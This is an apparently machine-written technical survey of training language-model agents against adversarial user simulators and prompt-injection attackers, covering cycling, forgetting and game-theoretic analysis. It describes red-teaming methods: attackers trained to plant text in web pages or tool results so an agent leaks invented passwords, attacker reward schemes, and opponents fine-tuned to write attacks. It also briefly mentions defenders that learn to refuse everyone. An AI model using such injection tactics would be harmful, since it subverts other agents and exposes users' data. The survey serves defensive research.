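# Cycling, forgetting and population methods when agents train against adversarial user simulators

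## Training an agent against an adversarial user simulator

Adversarial training with a user simulator is a way to prepare a language-model agent for users who are hard to serve. The agent talks to a customer and calls software tools to complete tasks. A second model, the user simulator, writes the customer's side of the conversation and earns a reward when the agent fails. Each model trains against the other's latest behaviour. As they adapt to each other, the two models can repeatedly return to earlier strategies (cycling), the agent can lose a defence it once had (forgetting), or it can become good only against the current simulator (overfitting). Researchers first met these problems when training programs to play games, and developers of language-model agents have borrowed their remedies, most of which involve keeping old opponents and training against them again.

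Customer service is the usual setting. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent has tools that read and change a shop's or an airline's database, and a written policy it must follow. A language model plays the customer from hidden instructions. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as changing a pending order, and 50 airline tasks (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The agent passes a task if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed.

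Reinforcement learning uses a check like this to train the agent. Suppose the agent attempts one task four times and scores 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. With two successes, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the four conversations "advantages" of +1, +1, −1 and −1. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the words and tool calls in the successful conversations more probable and those in the failed ones less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go. Only the agent's own output counts in the update; the user's turns and the tool results serve as context. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task, so a simulator that always defeats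 the agent is useless for training.

### From a fixed simulator to one that looks for failures

The simplest arrangement is to train the agent against a fixed simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a simulator, partly on human conversations, then freezes it and has it simulate the user while the agent trains with reinforcement learning.

An agent trained against a frozen simulator will find its quirks. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, give the example of a simulated patient who recites every symptom without the doctor having to ask properly. They also expect enough reinforcement learning to discover any odd message that makes the simulator cooperate, even though no human would give way to it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that, in successful conversations, simulated users who disclosed too much let a frozen agent get the same reward with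 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions. The benchmark did not train an agent with such users, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that they would harm a trained agent. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, trained agents against a frozen simulator and report that the agents overfit to its most typical behaviour.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EAU* that as the agent improves, conversations with an unchanging simulated user become redundant and miss the agent's remaining weaknesses. They use a coding agent to edit the simulator during the run.

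Researchers can instead write difficult users by hand, as *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) does with four behaviours: asking for unavailable services, going off on tangents, showing impatience, and sending incomplete messages. Tool-using agents did significantly worse with these users, but a hand-written list includes only the behaviours its designers thought of. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for difficult behaviour automatically. For each task, their program rewrites the simulator's tactical instructions over several generations and keeps the versions that make the agent fail most.

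The search needs a constraint, because the easiest way to make a refund agent fail is never to give the order number. Sharma and his co-authors score a conversation τ as

R(τ) = −(share of sub-tasks the agent completed) − β × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0),

with β = 5. A conversation is valid only if the user supplies all the necessary information and stays plausible, consistent and intent on the original goal; language-model judges decide this. The penalty outweighs anything the simulator could gain by cheating, at least as far as the judges notice the cheating.

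The automatic search found real weaknesses, but it did not make human ideas unnecessary. On τ-bench's retail tasks, it cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimated chance of succeeding four times out of four from 0.32 with a standard user to 0.10, lower than any of the hand-written behaviours did. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of booking dialogues, it brought the same model down only to 0.62, while the hand-written customer who asks for unavailable services brought it down to 0.16.

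The agent stays fixed in these experiments. The obvious next step is to train it on the failures and then search for new ones. Training against harder users does not automatically teach useful habits, however. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents for users whose messages have missing parts and found that getting the agent to ask more questions helped little. The agent already asked for most of the missing identifiers, but it struggled to recognise which requirement was still open before it acted.

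### Alternating optimization

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the training loop as an algorithm. Its attacker rewords harmful requests and its defender must refuse them, all in text without tools. For a refund agent and a user simulator, one round would run as follows.

1. Freeze the simulator, so that the agent faces a stable kind of user.
2. Collect conversations: the agent attempts each task several times against the frozen simulator.
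3. Reward each conversation by checking what the agent did.
4. Update the agent, then return to step 2 for a fixed number of updates.
5. Swap roles. Freeze the agent, have the simulator try several approaches to each task, reward those that make the agent fail, and update the simulator for a fixed number of steps. The next round starts again at step 1.

The opponent usually needs some preparation before the first round, because an ordinary assistant model often refuses to write attacks. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their opponent on worked examples.

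Freezing one side gives the other a stationary target. If both change at once, each faces a changing environment. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the source of instability when training a sales agent together with a simulated customer. It updates the customer half as often as the seller, with a learning rate ten times smaller. Other systems update both sides from the same batch of episodes. In each case, the opponent's next version depends on the agent's current one, so the two can keep adapting to each other.

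### User simulators and injection attackers

An adversary can also attack an agent without playing the user, by placing hostile instructions in something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. This is called an injection attack. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ARLAS, a method that trains an attacker to insert text at a random line of a web page. The attacker wins if the agent leaks invented private data such as a password. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can insert text several times during one task and adapt each attempt to what the agent did after the last one. The attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) writes the user's request as well as the tool definitions and tool results, but it prepares all of this in advance and does not hold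 a conversation.

Most of the direct evidence on cycling and forgetting in language-model agents comes from injection attackers, and it applies only partly to user simulators. An agent can defend against injections with something close to a rule: never follow instructions in a tool result. It has no such rule for users, because it is meant to carry out their requests. "Send the money to my other card" may come from a fraudster or from a customer whose old card has expired, and an agent that learns to ignore difficult users has failed at its job. User simulators also have a narrower set of tactics, because they must remain believable customers with achievable tasks, while an injection attacker may write whatever works. The mechanism behind cycling should still carry over, because it depends on the two sides adapting to each other and hardly at all on where the text appears. However, the size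 of a remedy's benefit may differ between the two settings.

### Zero-sum and general-sum rewards

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game the rewards need not cancel, and both sides can lose. The difference shows most clearly when the attack fails but so does the task. Three systems reward the agent and the attacker like this (agent first, attacker second):

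| Outcome | CoER | ARLAS | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, attack fails | +1, +0.05 | +1, −1 | +2, −2 |
| Task not done, attack fails | −0.2, +0.05 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Attack succeeds, task not done | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| Attack succeeds, task done | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

The 0.05 is a small bonus for a correctly formatted attack. In ARLAS, a leak ends the episode at once, so the last two ARLAS rows describe the same case. The AgentSafeEvo figures assume that all the agent's attempts at a task end the same way, because the attacker receives the negative of their average reward.

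AgentSafeEvo is zero-sum and CoER is explicitly general-sum. The ARLAS paper calls its game zero-sum, but its reward table makes it general-sum, because both sides get −1 when the task fails without a leak. This affects what the attacker learns. An ARLAS attacker gains nothing by confusing the agent until it gives up; it has to obtain the leak. An AgentSafeEvo attacker is also rewarded for plain obstruction, and its reward is highest on tasks where every attempt goes wrong, from which the agent learns nothing. Wang and colleagues partly correct for that by giving more weight, in both models' updates, to tasks on which the agent's results vary. Their reward also gives the same score to an agent that finishes the task while doing the harmful thing and one that stays safe but gets nothing done, whereas CoER treats the first as much worse.

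General-sum rewards suit simulated users because even a hostile customer loses, along with the agent, when he is denied a refund he is owed. Wang and colleagues reward their simulated car buyer for behaving realistically, and in their second task, a negotiation over a set of items, both sides get zero if they reach no deal. A purely zero-sum simulator is rewarded when the agent fails, even if the customer it plays doesn't get his refund, so it needs a validity check like the one above.

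### An invented example: the refund agent

The remaining terms are easiest to define on a small case. The following numbers are invented. A refund agent can follow one of three policies, and the user simulator can use one of three tactics:

- **Tactic A:** the customer demands a refund that the rules do not allow and keeps pressing.
- **Tactic B:** the customer has a valid claim but gives the details in fragments, some of them wrong at first.
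- **Tactic C:** the customer keeps drifting to other subjects.

Policy a1 applies the rules strictly. It holds firm against A but rejects the muddled valid claims of B. Policy a2 asks patiently for details, which suits B, while each question gives a C customer another opening to digress. Policy a3 settles the request quickly, which works with C and is a disaster with A, because it pays out. A fourth policy, a4, restates the request, checks the rules once and then acts. It is decent against everyone. The entries show how often the agent handles the case correctly:

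| | A | B | C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| a2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| a4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

We assume that the game is zero-sum, so the simulator minimizes these numbers, and that the agent commits to a policy before observing the simulator's tactic.

A **best response** is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. The agent's best response is a1 to tactic A, a2 to B, and a3 to C, and each scores 0.9. The simulator's best response is B to a1, C to a2, and A to a3, so with only these three policies the best responses form a cycle. Policy a4 is never the best response to a single tactic, because the specialist for that tactic scores 0.1 higher, but it can be the best response to a mixture of tactics.

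An **equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. If we leave a4 out for now, no pair of single strategies is an equilibrium, because one side can always gain by switching. If the agent instead picks one of its three remaining policies at random for each conversation, with equal probability, its average score against A is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.57. It scores the same against B and C, whose columns hold the same three numbers. If the simulator also picks its tactics with equal probability, the agent averages 0.57 whichever policy it uses, because each row also adds up to 1.7. Neither side can then gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and 0.57 is the value of the game.

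Adding a4 raises the value of the game to 0.8, which the agent can guarantee by playing a4. It cannot guarantee more, because against the even mixture of tactics a4 scores 0.8 and the specialists still score 0.57. The simulator has to keep mixing, because if it settled on A the agent would switch to a1 and score 0.9.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter notion of equilibrium, in which the defender sees each attack first and must give the best possible answer to every one. They prove that the defender's answers are always safe at such an equilibrium if every attack has a safe fallback, such as refusing. Their defender has such a fallback, but a refund agent does not, because refusing a valid claim is itself a failure. They acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so alternating optimization only approximates it.

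**Exploitability** is the best worst-case score available minus the agent's own worst-case score. Policy a1 scores lowest against B, at 0.2, so its exploitability is 0.57 − 0.2 = 0.37 without a4 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with a4. The even mixture of specialists has an exploitability of zero without a4 and 0.23 with it. For a real agent, nobody knows the best worst-case score, and testers can only estimate the agent's own worst case, which they can do by searching for new opponents against the frozen model.

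A **cross-play table** shows how saved checkpoints of the agent from every stage of training score against simulators from every stage. Suppose training produced a1, a2 and a3 while the simulator moved from A to B to C. The first three rows above are then the cross-play table of that run. A developer who tests each agent only against the simulator of its own stage sees only the diagonal, where every score is 0.9. The bottom-left corner of those three rows shows that a3 scores 0.2 against simulator A, against which a1 scored 0.9. Even the full table leaves out tactics that no simulator has yet found, so the lowest score in a row may overstate the agent's worst-case performance.

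## Cycling between strategies

Training cycles when the agent and its opponent return to strategies they had abandoned, because each strategy loses to the next in a loop. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines the loop for games in which both players choose from the same strategies. A list of strategies forms a cycle if each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Rock, paper, scissors is the shortest example.

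An agent chooses among policies and a user simulator chooses among tactics, so a cycle between them involves changes by both. The simulator finds a tactic that defeats the agent's policy, the agent finds a policy that handles the tactic, and so on until both return to their original strategies. A game can contain such a cycle without every training run following it, so we need to ask both whether the cycle exists and whether training follows it.

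### The loop in the refund example

The invented refund table contains a loop of six updates. Suppose the agent uses the strict policy a1 and the simulator uses tactic A, the unjustified demand.

| Update | Who trains | Change | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulator | A to B (muddled but valid claims) | 0.9 → 0.2 |
| 2 | Agent | a1 to a2 (patient questions) | 0.2 → 0.9 |
| 3 | Simulator | B to C (digressions) | 0.9 → 0.2 |
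| 4 | Agent | a2 to a3 (quick settlement) | 0.2 → 0.9 |
| 5 | Simulator | C to A | 0.9 → 0.2 |
| 6 | Agent | a3 to a1 | 0.2 → 0.9 |

After the sixth update, the run is back at a1 against A, and the seventh update repeats the first. A developer watching the training score sees it rise by 0.7 every time the agent trains, but the agent's worst-case score stays at 0.2.

Training never selects the balanced policy a4, because a specialist always does slightly better against the current tactic. Even a run that started at a4 would switch to a specialist and begin cycling.

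This outcome doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If each side has a finite list of strategies and always answers the other's latest choice in the same way, the run must eventually return to an earlier situation and repeat the same sequence from there. The only exception is a run that reaches a pair of single strategies that neither side would gain by leaving, and the refund table has no such pair, with or without a4.

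### The same thing with small steps

Reinforcement learning changes a model gradually instead of moving it straight to the best response. The standard toy model for gradual training is the game f(x, y) = xy. Here y is how strict the agent is, with negative values meaning lenient, and x is which customers the simulator plays, with positive values for unjustified demands and negative values for valid claims. The agent is trained to maximize xy, so it does best by being strict with unjustified demands and lenient with valid claims. The simulator is trained to minimize xy. The equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0.

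Each side moves its own number in the direction that helps it, by a step size η times the other side's number. If both move at the same moment,

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx.

Squaring both and adding them makes the terms in xy cancel, which leaves

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every update, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) show in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. With η = 0.1, one full turn takes about 63 updates and ends 37% further from the equilibrium. A smaller η slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

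If the two sides take turns, the agent responds to the simulator's new position, so y_new = y + ηx_new. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove that alternating updates preserve a quantity which in this game is x² + y² − ηxy. For η below 2, the points with a given value of that quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium, so the two sides keep going round it. A step size of 1 is unrealistically large, but it makes the numbers easy to check by hand:

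| Round | Simultaneous (x, y) | Alternating (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

The alternating run returns exactly to its start after six rounds. With other step sizes, it usually returns close to its start but not exactly to it.

These runs contain no randomness, so noise in the rewards can't be causing the cycling. Gidel and colleagues also show that the average of all the positions under alternating updates converges to the equilibrium, even though the current position never does. But a developer normally deploys the last checkpoint, which is whichever point on the ellipse the run stopped at.

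In alternating optimization of language models, each side makes many updates before the other responds, so it moves further than one small step but may not reach a best response.

### Splitting a game into a transitive and a cyclic part

Most games mix skill with rock-paper-scissors effects. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate the two. They write φ(v, w) for the result when agent v plays agent w, with positive numbers meaning that v wins. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the result is the difference between ratings:

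φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A game is cyclic if every agent's average result over the whole pool of opponents is zero, with its wins against some exactly balancing its losses against others. Balduzzi and his co-authors prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Each agent's rating is its average result, and the cyclic game is the part of the results that differences in rating don't account for. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the idea to training language models on human preferences, proves that this split is unique.

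In a transitive game, the same agent is best against every opponent because the opponent's rating only subtracts a constant. Training against the latest opponent therefore works well. In a cyclic game, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another by the same amount.

An agent and a user simulator have different strategies, so one rating per player is not enough. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split to any two-player game by giving each side its own ratings. In the refund table all three tactics are equally hard on average, so only the agent's ratings matter:

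| | Average score | Remainder against A | Remainder against B | Remainder against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.57 | +0.33 | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| a2 | 0.57 | +0.03 | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| a3 | 0.57 | −0.37 | +0.03 | +0.33 |
| a4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy a4 is better than the specialists by 0.23 on average, which is the transitive part. Against any one tactic, however, the right specialist gets 0.33 from the cyclic part, 0.1 more than a4's lead, so training against one tactic at a time pulls the agent away from a4.

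A remainder can exist without a loop. If one policy scores 0.9 and 0.7 against two tactics and another scores 0.8 and 0.3, the first is better against both, but ratings alone can't reproduce the four scores. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes this distinction in its subtitle, which calls real-world games "transitive, not additive".

The ratings also depend on which strategies are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors with a second copy of scissors. If we average over those four entries, rock appears best because it beats scissors twice. Checkpoints saved close together in a training run are nearly copies of one another, so they can distort an average in the same way.

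### Are real games mostly cyclic?

Czarnecki and colleagues claim that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top: very weak players lose to nearly everyone, very strong players beat nearly everyone, and players of middling strength have many styles that beat one another in loops. To test this, they took nine games and, for most of them, built about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of search programs, including some that tried to lose. They played these players against one another and counted how many strategies an equilibrium mixture needed at each level of strength. This count, which indicates how many styles matter at that level, was highest among players of middling strength.

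Records of human play also support this. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analysed one billion online chess games and found the most loops at middling ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The loops in the chess data peak at the most common rating, so some of the effect might come from having more players there to form loops.

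Czarnecki et al. also prove that long loops exist in any game where players can exchange a lot of information before the result becomes certain. Go, for example, has a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each strategy encodes an identity number in its opening moves, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. A long conversation between an agent and a customer is long enough to exchange such signals, but no reward would teach an agent to lose on purpose, so we can infer little from the theorem about the loops that would arise in training.

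The spinning top is more relevant to where training starts. Czarnecki and his co-authors argue that a good starting point, such as a model trained to imitate people, puts the first strategies high on the top, where there are fewer styles to cover. If so, a capable language model should cycle less than an agent that starts from nothing. This is a reasonable guess, but people did not choose user simulation because it was fun to play, so it may not have the same shape. In Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources that game theorists use as a test case, the number of necessary styles keeps growing with skill.

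### Must agent training cycle?

The argument that it must has five premises:

1. The agent and its opponent have conflicting rewards.
2. No single policy is best against every tactic.
3. Each side trains only against the other's latest version.
4. Nothing preserves a skill that the current opponent does not test.
5. The opponent can return to an old tactic when it starts to work again.

If all of these conditions hold, the two sides can't settle. They must eventually repeat themselves if they have a limited number of tactics, but might keep moving on to new ones if the number is unlimited.

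Cycling can occur even when the agent's and simulator's rewards are not completely opposed. Making the rewards general-sum would not by itself break the refund loop, because the loop depends only on which tactic the simulator prefers against each policy. For example, adding a realism penalty to the simulator's reward would not change those preferences if all three tactics are realistic.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender with general-sum rewards and penalises each model for moving away from a reference model, which weakens the fourth premise. A similar penalty in the xy game makes each side also lose (λ/2) times the square of its own number. With η = 0.1, a λ slightly above about 0.05 is enough to turn the simultaneous spiral inwards. However, the penalty pulls each model towards its reference, which in a real system may be some way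 from the equilibrium.

The most important objection is to the second premise. A language model can read the conversation and respond to the tactic the simulator is using. One policy could refuse when a customer presses for a refund the rules forbid, ask for details when a customer explains a valid claim in pieces, and settle quickly when a customer drifts. If it always recognised the tactic, it would score 0.9 against all three. The simulator would then gain nothing by switching, the agent would have no better policy to move to, and the loop would end.

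Imperfect recognition can still be useful. In the refund table, an agent that picks the right specialist with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, scores 0.4 + 0.5r against every tactic, which matches a4 when r is 0.8.

The simulator can still make tactics harder to recognise, for example by opening with a muddled claim and then demanding money that the customer isn't owed. Sometimes a fraudster and an honest customer would write the same words. If the order records don't distinguish them either, the agent must choose how strict to be with both. The best choice depends on how often the simulator plays each kind of customer, which is the xy game again.

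Alternating training also may not favour the flexible policy, even when the model can learn it. While the simulator uses only tactic A, an agent that is always strict and one that is strict only when appropriate both score 0.9, so the reward does not distinguish them. A capable model probably starts out with some flexibility, but it may forget the parts it does not use during training.

Cycling is therefore not inevitable. It is most plausible where the agent cannot tell its opponents apart, and much less plausible where a few more questions or a database lookup would identify the right response.

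### Recognising a cycle

A success rate that keeps falling and recovering is not enough to show a cycle, because other causes can produce a similar curve or an equally uninformative one.

- **Noisy rewards.** With 150 conversations per checkpoint, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Testing the same saved models on new conversations will change the pattern if it is noise, while a cycle will reappear.
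- **Improvement on both sides.** If the agent and the simulator get better at the same rate, the agent's score against the latest simulator stays flat. The newest agent will nevertheless do better than earlier agents against old simulators.
- **Collapse of one side.** The agent may learn to refuse everyone, or the simulator may start sending nonsense. The score then stays stuck near one value, and does not move through a series of distinct tactics. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) guards against a defender that refuses everything by mixing ordinary requests into its training and rewarding helpful answers to them.

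A cross-play table separates these cases. If the refund run went on for five stages, its table would look like this:

| | Simulator 1 (A) | Simulator 2 (B) | Simulator 3 (C) | Simulator 4 (A) | Simulator 5 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (a1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 (a2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent 3 (a3) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Agent 4 (a1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
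| Agent 5 (a2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The evidence for a cycle is that, down the first column, the score against simulator 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and then returns to 0.9 with agent 4, although nobody trained agent 4 against simulator 1 itself. Agent 4's whole row also matches agent 1's. If both sides were improving steadily, the scores would rise down every column. The high scores on the diagonal and the low ones just to its right could also appear under steady progress.

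The first three stages alone would show that agent 3 had lost a skill, but not that the run was cycling. A short run can show no sign of a loop. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has yet observed in full. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was stronger.

### Evidence from language models

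No prominent experiment seems to have measured a complete cycle in language-model training, though a lesser-known paper may have. This is only weak evidence that cycles are rare, because few researchers save every version of both models and test them against each other. The ARLAS experiments with injection attackers did produce cross-play tables, which the section on keeping every past opponent covers.

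*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test with conversational opponents. In a simplified simulation of New York City, 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach destinations while 100 "Red" agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. The Blue agents did not know which agents were on which side. Both populations began as copies of the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. After each generation, the researchers labelled the behaviour as desirable or undesirable, used a larger model to generate more examples, trained both sides on the result, and ran the simulation again. They compared ten generations, counting the untrained model as the first. Because the Red agents argue in conversation, they are more like an adversarial user simulator than an injection attacker, though they give the agent advice rather than ask it to do a task.

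The results went up and down:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue agents reaching their destination (%) | 46.0 | 47.3 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Blue agents visiting a billboard (%) | 76.0 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 77.3 | 76.0 |

With 150 agents, each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so many of these changes could be chance. Sinha and colleagues also report that the share of Red suggestions that Blue agents followed "oscillated" between 30% and 32.5% in the first seven generations, before settling between 29.8% and 30.7%. The generation 3 figure comes from 1,047 interactions and has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the entire oscillation is less than two standard errors wide.

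One Red tactic, urgency ("right now", "at peak hours"), declined and then returned. Its use fell from 9.3% to 3.8% over the first four generations and rose to 8.0% in the seventh. A cycling opponent would return to an old tactic in this way, and the agent would then have to relearn its old defence. Sinha and his co-authors argue that the Blue agents had instead kept their resistance, because urgency dropped back to 4.3% in the next generation. But these figures measure how often the Red agents used urgency, not how often it worked, and its use had risen again to 6.7% by the tenth generation.

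The rest of the Red agents' behaviour changed little. They suggested Flatiron and the High Line most often in the first, third and fourth generations, and the rate for scenic or cultural appeals stayed between 70% and 80% throughout. Cycling requires the defender to counter a tactic so that the attacker has a reason to switch, and the Blue agents never found a counter to the scenic appeals.

The researchers describe the result as "partial co-evolution with non-monotonic gains". They compared each Blue generation only with the Red generation of the same stage, so the experiment can't show whether the tenth Blue generation would still handle the first Red one.

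## Forgetting earlier weaknesses

An agent forgets when it does worse against an opponent than it did earlier in training. Measuring this requires testing the current agent against opponents from earlier stages. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defined a common measure of forgetting for image classifiers that learn one set of labels after another. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) applied it to language models that call tools.

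For each stored opponent, we take the best score that any earlier checkpoint achieved against it and subtract the current agent's score. Forgetting is the average of these differences:

F = average over stored opponents of (best earlier score − current score).

After three stages of the refund run, the agent uses policy a3 and has two earlier simulators behind it:

| Stored simulator | Best earlier score | Agent 3's score | Difference |
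|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tactic A) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 (tactic B) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

F is therefore 0.5, although agent 3 scores 0.9 against the simulator it is training with.

Some researchers compare the current score with the score immediately after training on that opponent, rather than with the best score. *COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) does this with a measure called backward transfer. Chaudhry et al. show the difference with a model whose accuracy on its first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as it learns three more tasks. Backward transfer is −0.2, the change from the initial 0.7, while their own measure gives a loss of 0.3, the drop from the peak of 0.8.

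Comparing against the best earlier score tends to overstate forgetting when the tests are small. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 0.7 and a developer tests each checkpoint on 100 conversations. The highest of five scores will be about 0.05 too high on average, so F will be about 0.05 even though the agent has forgotten nothing. The developer can avoid this by choosing the best checkpoint on one set of conversations and scoring it again on another.

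### Forgetting without cycling, and cycling without forgetting

Suppose a refund agent refuses unjustified demands 90% of the time. The simulator switches to valid but muddled claims and keeps finding new ways to muddle them. As the agent learns to accept these claims, its refusal rate for unjustified demands falls to 60%. The simulator doesn't return to unjustified demands, because the agent handles its latest muddled claims correctly only 50% of the time. The agent has forgotten part of a defence, but the run isn't cycling because no earlier tactic returns.

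Now suppose the developer keeps policies a1, a2 and a3 as three frozen models and only chooses which one to run against the latest simulator. The choices go a1, a2, a3, a1, as in the refund loop. No weights change, so the agent cannot have lost a skill. But F is still 0.5 after the third stage, because it measures only the fall in the score.

One way to tell the two apart is to train a single agent against all the stored simulators at once. If it scores 0.9 against each, one policy can handle them all and the earlier agent's losses were avoidable. If the best it can do is 0.8 against each, like a4, some of the loss comes from the payoffs. In the refund example, an agent that settled on a4 would still have an F of 0.1, so 0.4 of agent 3's F of 0.5 was avoidable.

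Faulty software can also look like forgetting. *SEAGym* (2026) replays every saved version of a self-modifying agent on the same 80 tasks. The agent's updates change the software around the language model but not its weights. One agent ended with a net gain, but an intermediate version failed many tasks because an update had broken the code that builds its messages.

### How training erodes a skill

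On-policy reinforcement learning trains only on conversations between the current agent and the current simulator. Once the simulator drops a tactic, no reward depends on how the agent would respond to it, but updates still change weights that the old response depends on.

A toy model with three weights shows how this works. The agent approves a refund with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is w + v_A for type A customers, who make unjustified demands, and w + v_B for type B customers, who have valid claims. The shared weight w acts like a general inclination to say yes, while v_A and v_B each affect only one type. The agent starts out good at refusing A, and then the simulator plays only B. Each update raises w and v_B by the same amount, because both have the same effect on s.

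| | w | v_A | v_B | Correct on A | Correct on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| After some training on B | 1 | −2 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| After more training on B | 2 | −2 | 2 | 50% | 98% |

The agent met no A customers during this training, but its refusals with them became no better than chance. Most of the loss came late, when the agent dropped 23 points on A while gaining its last 10 points on B.

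In a real model, the effect on A of one small update on B is approximately

change in A's score ≈ η × (g_A · g_B),

where η is the step size, g_A and g_B are the directions in weight space that most improve each score, and the dot is their inner product. If the two directions partly oppose each other, as they do here, every step towards B loses some of A. If they agree, the agent gets better at A without practising it.

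Old situations can also disappear from training because the agent stops reaching them. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) shows this in an environment with two states. The agent already knows how to move to one state and stay there. A small disturbance to its weights makes it visit the other state more often, and what it learns there pushes the weights further from the skill it had. Similarly, a customer service agent that has learned to placate angry customers in the opening turns could forget how to make the database calls that should follow if it rarely gets that far.

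Continuing to sample an old tactic is less effective at preventing forgetting when the agent handles that tactic well. In GRPO, every attempt gets an advantage of zero when all attempts in its group succeed, just as when they all fail. If the agent succeeds 98% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight will contain a failure. The reward therefore starts to correct forgetting only after failures have become more common.

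### Remedies that need no stored opponent

Penalizing a model for moving away from a reference model can limit forgetting as well as damp cycles. The penalty usually grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible replies. Sood et al. use this penalty when training a language model on nine successive types of prompt injection.

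How well the divergence penalty protects against forgetting depends on which model serves as the reference and which conversations the trainer measures the divergence on. In COPA, the reference has had general security training but hasn't encountered any of the nine attack types. The penalty can preserve what that model could already do, but it pulls the agent back from every defence it learns afterwards. The trainer also computes the divergence only on conversations in the current batch, so the agent's replies to a tactic the attacker no longer uses can drift without directly incurring a penalty.

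COPA therefore also replays stored attack texts, a method covered in the section on keeping every past opponent. COPA's backward transfer was 0.119 better than the strongest competing defence's, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the replay. The attacks also came from a fixed list, so no opponent adapted to the defender.

Chaudhry et al. penalise changes to the weights instead:

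penalty = (λ/2) × sum over all weights of importance × (change in the weight)².

The penalty uses squared gradients from earlier training to estimate each weight's importance, so it can protect an old skill without old examples. In the toy model, w and v_A matter for refusing A customers, but v_B does not. A strong penalty would hold w near 0 and let v_B alone rise to 2, which would give 88% on both kinds of customer.

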